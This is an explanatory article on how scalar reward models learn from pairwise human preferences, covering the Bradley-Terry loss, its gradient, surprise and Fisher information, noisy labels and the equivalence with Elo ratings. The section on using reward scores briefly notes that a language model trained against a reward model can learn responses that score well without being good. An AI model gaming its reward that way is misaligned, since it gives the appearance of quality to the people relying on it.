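# How reward models learn from pairwise human preferences

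## What a reward model is and what it is trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which estimates how good people would find that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. RLHF suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or clarity. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

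Training uses a reward model as a middle step because human judgement is slow. A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that paying people to rate all of it would cost far too much. A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements and can then score any number of new responses, using only the computation needed to run a network.

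Those judgements are usually comparisons rather than scores. Two annotators may give the same answer different scores but still agree on which of two answers is better. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that comparisons are often more reliable.

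### One training example

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old could understand. One response gives three plain sentences about sunlight and air, and the other gives a paragraph on scattering, with an equation. An annotator prefers the plain one. The training example then consists of the prompt, the plain response labeled as chosen, and the other response labeled as rejected.

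The training example does not record how much better the chosen response was. Annotators often answer on a graded scale, but Lambert describes the most common practice as keeping the direction of the preference and dropping its strength. The example also omits the reason for the preference. The label about the sky could reflect a taste for simple words, a taste for short answers or a dislike of equations, and only other comparisons can distinguish between these explanations. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts this among the main weaknesses of the approach, since the network has to rely on statistical patterns across similar examples to fill in what each label leaves out.

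Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once instead of comparing one pair at a time. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed each annotator between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so their roughly 33,000 prompts produced many more than 33,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare a tie, which was stored as half a preference for each side, or say that they could not compare the two. The researchers discarded the pairs that people could not compare.

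The labels are noisy. The annotators Ouyang and colleagues hired to produce training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on labels from some of these annotators predicted that group's choices with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of annotators left out of training with 69.6%. The models therefore learned something that carries over from one person to another, but they shouldn't be expected to predict nearly every choice when the annotators themselves disagree.

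The annotator can be a person or a language model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference data now often relies on language models as judges. The training procedure is the same in both cases.

### From text to a score

Most reward models are built from ordinary language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector, often a few thousand numbers, at each token's position. Its last layer normally converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer from a model they had already trained to follow instructions and made the network output a single number instead.

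The usual design today has two parts. The backbone is the pretrained language model, which turns text into vectors. The score head is one small linear layer on top. The head reads only the vector at the last token of the response, often a special marker for the end of the text. There is a simple reason for using the last position. In this type of language model the vector at any position depends only on the text up to that point, so the final vector is the only one that depends on the whole prompt and the whole response. This vector is the representation, written $h$. The head multiplies each entry of $h$ by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

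$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where $r$ is the score, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. In a typical training run both the head and the backbone change, so a comparison can alter the weights $w$ and also the way in which the network represents text in the first place.

A reward model can be smaller than the language model it helps to train. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) even for a language model with 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses even smaller reward models, built on backbones with between half a billion and two billion parameters.

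The same network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, each with the prompt in front of it. The training loss then compares the two scores. Because the comparison happens outside the network, a finished reward model can score a single response on its own.

### From two scores to a loss

Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Let $d$ be the score gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The model assumes that the probability of the observed preference is

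$$p = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a probability of one half, a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, a gap of 4 gives about 0.98, and a gap of −2 gives about 0.12. In an older and perhaps more intuitive form of the formula, each item has a positive strength, and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The two forms are the same if the strength is $e$ raised to the power of the score. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap.

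The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For one comparison it is minus the natural logarithm of $p$:

$$L = -\log p = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the network currently gives the plain answer about the sky a score of 1.2 and the technical one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the plain answer is about 0.69. The annotator does prefer it, so the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the technical answer, the gap would have been −0.8, the predicted probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The loss shrinks toward zero as $p$ approaches 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

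If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset under the model is the product of the individual values of $p$. The logarithm in the loss turns that product into a sum, so minimising the total loss means finding the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, an old statistical method used here with a neural network computing the rewards. The book also cautions that using the formula doesn't require believing that human values are a single number or that people choose along a logistic curve. The model is an approximation that works on the kind of responses annotators have compared.

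The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases slightly. At each step, the training program changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and it multiplies the gradient by a constant, the learning rate, to set the size of the change. A batch is the group of comparisons whose losses the program averages before each step.

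### Where the method came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a specimen of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different days does not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that the excellence an observer perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The closer two specimens' typical values are, the more their fluctuations overlap and the more evenly the verdicts split, so he could estimate the distance between them from the proportion of wins. In the simplest of his five cases, where every specimen fluctuates equally and independently, a specimen that wins 69% of the time lies about 0.7 standard deviations of the fluctuation above its rival.

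In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version now named after them, which uses the logistic curve instead of the curve derived from the normal distribution. Ernst Zermelo had already studied the same model in the 1920s, for tournament results. On the logistic scale, a 69% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.8, as in the example above. The two curves have similar shapes, and the gaps differ mainly because they are measured in different units.

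These methods estimated one value for each item on a fixed list, so a new handwriting specimen had no value until somebody had compared it with another. Christiano and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network, which could score things that no person had judged. Their annotators chose between two video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the average choice took three to five seconds. The network gave a reward to each moment in a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learning system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Christiano and colleagues likened the learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess, an analogy since repeated in popular explanations.

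Other researchers applied the technique to text, first for tasks such as summarisation. Ouyang and colleagues then used it on a broad range of requests from users of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, with about 40 contractors as annotators. The annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. RLHF became widely known soon afterwards, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

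### What developers do with the scores

A reward model is mainly used to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a language model trained this way can learn to write responses that score well but aren't good.

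Reward models also have simpler uses. In rejection sampling, developers generate several responses to each prompt, score them all and train the language model further on the best. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the language model unchanged and return the highest-scoring response. Ouyang and colleagues also used their reward model to decide which of several versions of an instruction-trained model to keep. Some of these uses need only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on their size. That difference affects the choice between the two main kinds of reward model in use now.

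### Scalar and generative reward models today

The network described so far is a scalar reward model because it outputs a single number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to generate text. It typically writes a critique of the responses or reasoning about them, then ends with a verdict in words.

Lambert reports that Bradley-Terry reward models are the most common kind and account for most preference tuning. Recent work shows at least that they are still in use. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) uses scalar models trained with the loss above as its test bed, and the work on maths tutors does the same on a small scale. But much of the research interest has moved to generative models. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares its own generative design with seven leading reward models, six generative and one scalar.

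Sources disagree about whether scalar or generative reward models are more accurate. According to Lambert, generative models tend to score lower than scalar models on the standard tests. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models were clearly better at ranking responses when both kinds were trained on the same preference data. The newer result is probably the better guide to current models, because the works on generative reward models that Lambert cites date from 2024 and 2025. *RRC* also found that most of this advantage disappeared when the models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Its explanation is that scalar models learn to score each response, while generative models learn to state which response is better, so developers have to extract a score from them, for example from the probability they assign to a particular verdict.

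A scalar model also takes less computation, because it needs only one pass over the text, while a generative model must write its judgement token by token. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models to carry out long tasks with tools, identifies generative reward computation as a primary bottleneck on training speed. Its own system, however, uses fixed rules and language models that check responses against written criteria, rather than preference scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the scalar and generative designs to try to get the benefits of both.

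Published recipes for large models mix reward sources in the same way. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines rules, a trained reward model and a separate critique model. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), uses rules, "outcome reward models" and generative reward models, which it describes as harder to exploit but more variable in their verdicts. The term "outcome reward model" has several meanings in the literature and often refers to a network that predicts whether an answer is correct, so its use in *GLM-5* is limited evidence of Bradley-Terry training.

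Some developers don't use a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. For preferences, some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test suite for reward models, acknowledges reports that these simpler methods work better in many cases, but still describes reward models as in use throughout the later stages of language model training.

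This evidence comes from a textbook, research papers and published recipes, and doesn't include a count of the systems in use. It suggests that the scalar model is still the usual choice when developers have preference data and want to score each response with little compute, and that large projects now often supplement or replace it with other sources of reward. The loss is also used beyond scalar models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model that judges each response against a fixed reference answer, and its developers trained it on pairs of responses with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one for scalar models.

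## The update from one comparison and what surprise means in it

The loss on a comparison depends on the network only through the score gap $d$ between the chosen and rejected responses, so the size of the update depends in part on the derivative of the loss with respect to $d$. The magnitude of this derivative is one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice before the update. This prediction error is what people usually mean when they say that reward models learn more from surprising judgements, but "surprising" can also refer to two other quantities, which behave quite differently.

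### From the loss to the two scores

Writing out the logistic function in $-\log \sigma(d)$ gives

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right)$$

The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, multiplied by the derivative of the argument. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = -\frac{e^{-d}}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The fraction on the right equals $1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$, which is $1 - p$. The slope is therefore

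$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = -(1 - p)$$

The minus sign means that the loss falls as the gap grows. In the example of the two answers about the sky, if the annotator prefers the technical answer, the gap is −0.80 and the predicted probability is 0.31, so the slope should be −0.69. Raising the gap by 0.01, to −0.79, lowers the loss by 0.0069, from 1.1711 to 1.1642, which matches the predicted slope.

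Now imagine a model that stores one free number for each response, so that training can change any score without touching the others. Raising the chosen score by a small amount raises the gap by that amount, and raising the rejected score lowers it by that amount. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$r_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow r_{\text{chosen}} + \eta(1 - p)$$

$$r_{\text{rejected}} \leftarrow r_{\text{rejected}} - \eta(1 - p)$$

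The two changes are equal and opposite, so the sum of the two scores stays the same while the gap grows by $2\eta(1 - p)$. Elo's formula for chess ratings has the same form.

The rule can also be understood without calculus. Before the label arrives, the model predicts that the eventual winner will win with probability $p$ and the other response with probability $1 - p$. Afterwards, the outcome is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Subtracting the predictions from the outcomes gives $1 - p$ for the winner and $-(1 - p)$ for the loser, which are the two changes before the learning rate scales them. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calls this difference a residual and sums up the rule as "Surprise drives learning".

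A real reward model has no free number for each response, because the same parameters produce every score. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1 - p)\,\nabla_\theta\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient in this way and use the name "prediction error" for the size of the factor in front. The remaining factor measures how sensitive the gap is to each parameter, and it can differ a great deal between two pairs with the same prediction error. With one free number per response that sensitivity is the same for every pair, so the prediction error alone sets the step.

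### One update by hand

In the sky example, the stored scores are 1.2 for the plain answer and 0.4 for the technical one, and we use a learning rate of 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy. An annotator prefers the technical answer. The prediction error is 0.690, so the technical answer's score rises by 0.345 to 0.745 and the plain answer's falls by 0.345 to 0.855. The plain answer is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 0.80 to 0.11.

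If the annotator had preferred the plain answer, as the model predicted, the prediction error would have been 0.310 and each score would have moved by 0.155. The unexpected label moves the scores 2.2 times as far as the expected one. This difference comes entirely from the model's prediction, since both labels carry the same amount of text and cost the same to collect.

Repeating the update with the same unexpected label gives the following sequence.

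| Update | Gap before | Prediction error | Change in each score | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.690 | 0.345 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.527 | 0.264 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.397 | 0.199 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.307 | 0.153 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.246 | 0.123 | 1.37 |

The steps shrink because each update raises the gap, and a larger gap makes the next prediction error smaller. This happens at any positive learning rate. After about a hundred repetitions, the gap would be only about 4.6.

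The second update reverses the order of the two answers, but the scores keep moving afterwards. Even when the model already ranks a pair correctly, the prediction error is above zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, but by smaller amounts. Surprise in this sense is a matter of degree, and even an expected label is somewhat surprising.

### Prediction error, loss and information

The table below compares the prediction error with two other quantities that people call surprise or informativeness. A negative gap means the model ranked the pair in the wrong order.

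| Score gap $d$ | Predicted probability $p$ | Prediction error $1 - p$ | Loss $-\log p$ | $p(1 - p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.313 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.197 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 3.049 | 0.045 |

The loss is a standard measure of surprise. Information theorists call $-\log p$ the surprisal, or Shannon surprise, of an event with probability $p$. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compared 18 mathematical definitions of surprise used in research on the brain and behaviour, including both $1 - p$ and $-\log p$. They showed that either one can be computed from the other, since $1 - p = 1 - e^{-L}$ when $L$ is the surprisal, and that the two always rank events in the same order.

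For that reason Modirshanechi and colleagues treat the two measures as indistinguishable in experiments that ask whether surprise explains, say, a change in brain activity, unless the analysis allows only a straight-line relation between surprise and its effect. That exception applies to gradient descent, because the step is proportional to $1 - p$. Moving from a gap of −3 to a gap of −6 nearly doubles the loss, which is the surprisal, from 3.05 to 6.00. But it raises the prediction error only from 0.953 to 0.998, so the second mistake moves the scores less than 5% further than the first.

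The training loss curve is therefore a poor guide to which comparisons are changing the model. A few badly misranked pairs can dominate the average loss, even though each changes the scores only slightly more than a pair misranked by 3 does.

The last column of the table, $p(1 - p)$, is largest when the two scores are equal and has the same value at gaps of 3 and −3, so it does not depend on which response the annotator chose. It is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, since the slope is $p - 1$ and $p$ changes with the gap at the rate $p(1 - p)$. This is the curvature of the loss, or how fast the prediction error changes as the gap changes. A small increase in the gap reduces the prediction error noticeably when the scores are nearly equal, but has almost no effect when the gap is large in either direction.

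The other way starts before anyone has labelled the pair. Call the probability that the higher-scoring response wins $p$. If it does win, the slope has size $1 - p$, and if it loses, the slope has size $p$. Squaring each slope and weighting it by its probability gives

$$p(1 - p)^2 + (1 - p)p^2 = p(1 - p)$$

This expected squared slope is the Fisher information of the comparison, which measures how precisely comparisons of that pair can determine the gap between its two scores. After $n$ independent comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1 - p)}$. With evenly matched responses, 100 comparisons give a standard error of 0.2. If the true gap is 3, the same precision takes about 550 comparisons, because nearly all of them favor the same response, which makes a gap of 3 hard to tell from a gap of 4.

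Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain the point with chess: a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the ability of either. They used Fisher information to decide which pairs to send to annotators. For a reward model with a linear score head, the information about the head's weights from a set of comparisons is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\,(h_{i,1} - h_{i,2})(h_{i,1} - h_{i,2})^{\top}$$

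where $h_{i,1}$ and $h_{i,2}$ are the representations of the two responses in pair $i$. The result is a matrix, because the head has many weights and a comparison can be informative about some of them and not others. A useful pair has an uncertain outcome and also two responses whose representations differ.

Their experiments suggest that an uncertain outcome isn't enough by itself to make a pair worth labelling. The selection methods they compared included picking pairs with predicted probabilities near one half, picking pairs with the largest predicted gaps, and picking sets of pairs that make the determinant of the matrix above large, a standard criterion in the design of experiments. Each round drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and each method chose between 125 and 1,000 of them for labelling. Across two datasets and three language models, the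 determinant method gave better and more stable results than the alternatives with the same number of labels. Existing reward models supplied the labels instead of human annotators, so the result is better evidence about how to choose pairs than about how well the method works when human labels are inconsistent.

### Where the gradient is largest

With the sensitivity of the gap held fixed, the gradient is largest when the model is confidently wrong, meaning that it scored the rejected response far above the chosen one. The prediction error is 0.953 at a gap of −3, but only 0.5, the middle of its range, when the two scores are equal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide to models that make fast decisions, gives the correct formula for the gradient but wrongly says that gradients "are largest for pairs where the model assigns similar scores". Distinguishing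 prediction error from information clears up this common misstatement.

Roitman also writes that gradients vanish as the model becomes confident. This is true only if the confidence favours the response the annotator chose. A model with a gap of −3 is just as confident as a model with a gap of 3, but its prediction error is about twenty times as large.

The claim would be right if the model already ranked every pair correctly, because all the gaps would then be positive and the closest pairs would have the largest prediction errors. People may be picturing this case when they think of training as sharpening fine distinctions. But a dataset with noisy human labels will contain pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels.

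The other reading concerns the average over both possible labels. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average size of the slope before the label arrives is

$$p(1 - p) + (1 - p)p = 2p(1 - p)$$

which is 0.5 for equal scores and 0.09 for scores that differ by 3. So similar scores do give the largest expected gradient, as long as nobody knows the label yet. Once the label is known, the gradient depends on what the label was. At a difference of 3, about 95% of labels produce a tiny step of 0.047 and the other 5% produce a step of 0.953 in the opposite direction. Each group contributes the same total push, 0.045 per comparison on average, and the two cancel. An accurate model therefore has no average tendency to move.

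The Stanford course teaches that unexpected outcomes cause large updates and that comparisons with probabilities near one half are the most informative. These facts are compatible because the first is about comparisons that already have labels and the second is about comparisons that still need them. A developer choosing unlabelled pairs for annotation therefore has good reason to look for close scores. But filtering a labelled dataset the same way, in the hope of keeping the pairs with the largest gradients, would discard the pairs where the model and the annotators disagree most.

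### Why the factor cannot exceed one

Since $p$ is a probability, $1 - p$ lies between 0 and 1. In the model with one free number per response, a single comparison therefore raises the chosen score by at most the learning rate and widens the gap by at most twice the learning rate, however large the mistake.

The loss has no upper limit, even though its slope does. When $d$ is a large negative number, $\log(1 + e^{-d})$ is almost exactly $-d$, so the loss keeps rising in nearly a straight line as $d$ falls, without getting noticeably steeper.

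The next table compares how hard four losses push the gap $d$ upward, measured as minus the slope of the loss with respect to $d$. Squared error needs a target gap, which the label doesn't provide, so the table uses a target of 1 and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(d - 1)^2$. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - d)$. The Brier score, $(1 - p)^2$, is squared error on the probability instead of the gap.

| Score gap $d$ | $-\log p$ | Squared error on the gap | Hinge loss | Brier score |
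|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | −2 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 2 | 1 | 0.287 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 4 | 1 | 0.086 |
| −10 | almost 1 | 11 | 1 | below 0.001 |

With squared error on the gap, there is no upper limit on how hard one comparison can push the scores. If the target gap is 1, a comparison with a gap of −10 pushes eleven times as hard as one with a gap of 0, so a few extreme pairs can control the direction of training. Squared error also penalizes gaps larger than the target, so a model that correctly scores one response 3 points above another is pushed to bring the scores closer together. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a single comparison always pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down.

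Squared error also has the same curvature at every gap, which changes which comparisons are informative. Shen and colleagues point out that if the model is a linear regression with normally distributed noise, the factor $p(1 - p)$ disappears from the Fisher information, leaving only the difference between the representations. Under that model, a contest between a champion and a beginner is as informative as a close match, because the observer is assumed to see a numerical margin and not just who won.

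The hinge loss limits how hard it pushes a pair, but the push is the same for every gap below the margin. A pair at −10 gets the same push as a pair at 0, and once the gap reaches the margin the push stops. Roitman describes its use in training search models to score relevant documents above irrelevant ones, where this sudden stop keeps training from working on pairs that are already well separated. The Bradley-Terry loss behaves like a hinge with the corner smoothed out. Its push approaches 1 for very wrong rankings and 0 for very right ones, varying continuously with the prediction error in between.

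The Brier score shows what the logarithm contributes. Its push is $2p(1 - p)^2$, which peaks at about 0.30 when $p$ is one third and then shrinks as the mistake gets worse. At a gap of −10 the comparison has practically no effect, because the logistic curve is almost flat far from zero and a small change in the gap hardly changes the probability. With the logarithm, the probability still changes at the rate $p(1 - p)$, but the derivative of $-\log p$ divides that rate by $p$. This leaves a push of $1 - p$, which is close to 1 when the model is confidently wrong.

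The ceiling applies only to the prediction error. In a neural network, the sensitivity of the gap to the parameters has no general limit, so the total change in the parameters can still be large.

### What the prediction error leaves out

A prediction error of 0.5 can arise in two different situations. The model may have seen hundreds of comparisons between two responses on which annotators split evenly, or the responses may be unlike anything in the training data and happen to have equal scores. If each response's score is a separate free parameter, the next label changes the scores by the same amount in both cases.

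A method that tracked its uncertainty would update less from an equally surprising result when it had already seen more evidence. Imagine two observers estimating how often one response beats another. One has seen nothing and considers every win rate equally likely. The other started from the same position and has since seen 499 wins and 499 losses. Both predict a win with probability one half, so a win gives both a prediction error of 0.5 and a surprisal of 0.693. Under Bayes' rule, the win raises the first observer's estimate to 0.667 and the second's to about 0.5005.

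Modirshanechi and colleagues describe measures that capture this difference. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the distributions of beliefs before and after the observation. For the two observers above, it is about 0.307 and 0.0005, a ratio of roughly 600 to 1. Strong prior confidence makes Bayesian surprise smaller in this example because one observation barely changes a well-supported belief. Another measure, confidence-corrected surprise, is instead designed to increase with confidence, based on the intuition that a violated expectation should be more surprising to someone who held it firmly. Both measures require a distribution over possible beliefs, but a standard reward model has only one score for each response. The Stanford course lists the absence of uncertainty estimates as a limit of maximum likelihood in general.

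This omission matters most for a single update in isolation. When training uses the whole dataset, the earlier comparisons continue to pull the scores toward the values that fit them. A score based on hundreds of comparisons is therefore harder to change permanently than a score based on one, even though the model doesn't record how many comparisons each score is based on.

The formula also doesn't include the reliability of the label. Xie and colleagues state the usual view that a pair the model misranks by a large margin should cause a strong correction, and a correctly ranked pair a weak one. This is sensible if the label is right, but they also describe human preferences as ambiguous and noisy, and Ouyang and colleagues' annotators often disagreed. A large prediction error can mean that the scores are wrong, that an annotator misread a response, or that the annotator has an unusual taste,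 and the update is the same in every case.

The better a reward model already ranks a pair, the more a wrong label for that pair affects it relative to a correct one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which is about removing biases from reward models, calculates that swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the gradient and multiplies its size by $e^d$, where $d$ is the gap under the original label. This is because the prediction error changes from $1 - p$ to $p$, and $p/(1 - p) = e^d$. At a gap of 0, wrong and right labels produce gradients of equal size. At a gap of 3, the wrong label's gradient is about 20 times as large, so one mislabelled copy of a pair roughly cancels 20 correctly labelled copies. At a gap of 5, the ratio is about 148. The prediction error can't exceed 1, which limits the effect of a wrong label but doesn't reduce its influence relative to labels the model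 expected.

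## Elo ratings: the same update on a table of scores

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised his rating system around 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. A chess rating list is a table with one score per player. Applying the previous section's update to this table gives Elo's rule in different units.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues described their rewards as "a preference ranking scale analogous to the famous Elo ranking system developed for chess". They explained that a difference in Elo points estimates the probability that one player beats another, just as a difference in predicted reward estimates the probability that a person prefers one clip to another. Popular explanations often extend the analogy from what score differences predict to how scores change after each result, which is a stronger claim.

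### The expected score and the update

Before a game between players A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, Elo's formula gives A an expected score of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With no draws, this is A's probability of winning. The 400 sets the units, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Elo Uncovered*). This value is a convention. FIFA, football's governing body, uses 600 for its national team ratings (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019, *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*).

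After the game, A's rating changes by

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. The constant $K$, the K-factor, is the largest change one game can cause.

Suppose a player rated 1400 plays one rated 1600, with $K = 32$. The weaker player's expected score is 0.240. The table shows how each result changes the ratings.

| Result | Change for the 1400 player | Change for the 1600 player |
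|---|---|---|
| 1400 player wins | +24.3 | −24.3 |
| Draw | +8.3 | −8.3 |
| 1600 player wins | −7.7 | +7.7 |

The upset moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result. The changes are equal and opposite because both players have the same K-factor. Boubdir and colleagues give standard chess K-factors of 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players. If the 1600 player had a K-factor of 16, that player would lose only 12.2 points in the upset, while the novice would still gain 24.3.

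Counting a draw as half a point is convenient, but Elo's formula doesn't include a probability of drawing. An expected score of 0.240 could mean that the weaker player wins 24% of games and loses the rest, or draws 48% and loses the rest. Szczecinski and Djebbi call this a "logical void" and propose a version of Elo that adjusts to how often draws occur. Reward model training also lacks a probability for ties when it stores a tie as half a preference for each response. A tie then leaves equal scores unchanged and pulls unequal scores together.

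### Elo as gradient descent

Multiplying Elo points by $\ln 10 / 400$, or about 0.00576, converts them into the units of the Bradley-Terry model, so one Bradley-Terry unit is about 174 Elo points. The conversion replaces the powers of 10 in Elo's formula with powers of $e$, which makes the expected score the logistic function of the rating gap. The 200-point gap between the two players becomes 1.151, and $\sigma(-1.151)$ is 0.240, as before.

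The K-factor converts the same way, so $K = 32$ is a learning rate of about 0.184. Multiplying 0.184 by the prediction error of 0.760 gives a step of 0.140, which is 24.3 Elo points. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives the usual range of K-factors in chess as 10 to 40, which converts to learning rates of about 0.06 to 0.23. The learning rate of 0.5 in the sky example converts to a K-factor of 87.

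Some machine learning papers use the name "Elo" without converting scores to the chess scale. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives three actions the "Elo scores" 0, $\log 2$ and $\log 9$, so the second action beats the first with probability two thirds and the third beats the first with probability nine tenths. On the chess scale, those scores would be 0, 120 and 382.

Szczecinski and Djebbi show step by step why the two updates agree. Write all the ratings, in Bradley-Terry units, as one list $\theta$. Describe each game by a list $x$ of the same length, with 1 in the winner's position, −1 in the loser's and 0 everywhere else. In a league of players A, B and C, a win for A over C is $x = (1, 0, -1)$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives

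$$x \cdot \theta = \theta_A - \theta_C$$

which is the score gap. The model is therefore logistic regression with one indicator per player, and the gradient of its loss for one game, by the derivation in the previous section, is $-(1 - p)\,x$. A step against this gradient changes the winner's and loser's ratings exactly as derived there. Player B's rating stays where it was, because B's entry in $x$ is zero.

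The usual way to fit a logistic regression is to add up the gradients from all the games, take a step, and repeat until the ratings stop changing. Elo's method takes one step after each game and never uses that game again. This is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small part of the data, here a single game. According to Szczecinski and Djebbi, Elo reached the rule by combining a probability model with strong intuition, without defining what the ratings should optimise.

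### Order, noise and convergence

Because Elo uses each game once, the final ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose players A and B both start at 1500 and win one game each against the other, with $K = 32$. If A wins first, the ratings become 1516 and 1484. B then gains about 17.5 points for beating a higher-rated player and finishes at about 1501.5, while A finishes at 1498.5. In the opposite order, A finishes ahead. Fitting both games at once would give them equal ratings.

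Boubdir and colleagues measured how the order of comparisons affects Elo ratings, using simulated comparisons between two language models. They generated 1,000 results, shuffled them into different orders and recalculated the ratings for each order. When the better model won 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When it won close to half the time, the ratings from a single order could put the worse model ahead, and large K-factors made this more likely. Averaging over at least 100 orders made the ratings stable.

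The order of chess games contains information because players improve and decline. Tang and colleagues recalculated the ratings of online chess players after shuffling all their games 100 times. The ratings from the true order were a clear outlier, which should not happen if order were irrelevant. Weighting recent games more heavily makes sense for such players, but it only adds noise when the things being compared never change.

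A small K-factor reduces the noise but slows learning. In another simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, model A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never played C. With $K = 1$, the average ratings over 100 orders were 1496 for A, 1343 for B and 1361 for C, which wrongly placed C above B. Slow convergence explains most of this error, and more games would have corrected it. The researchers present it as a failure of transitivity, the property that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three models started at 1400, and B quickly lost points to A, but C could only lose points by playing B. If each pairing had 1,000 games, the average path of Elo's update would leave B about 15 points behind C, close to the 19 points in the simulation.

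Elo ratings never settle if the K-factor stays constant, because every result moves them. In *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, Cortez and Tossounian (2024) studied players with fixed skills and random pairings. They proved that the ratings approach a stable distribution around the true skills, so each rating keeps fluctuating, but the pattern of fluctuations stops changing. For small K-factors, the typical error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{K}$. Simulations match that rate, so halving the error requires dividing the K-factor by four.

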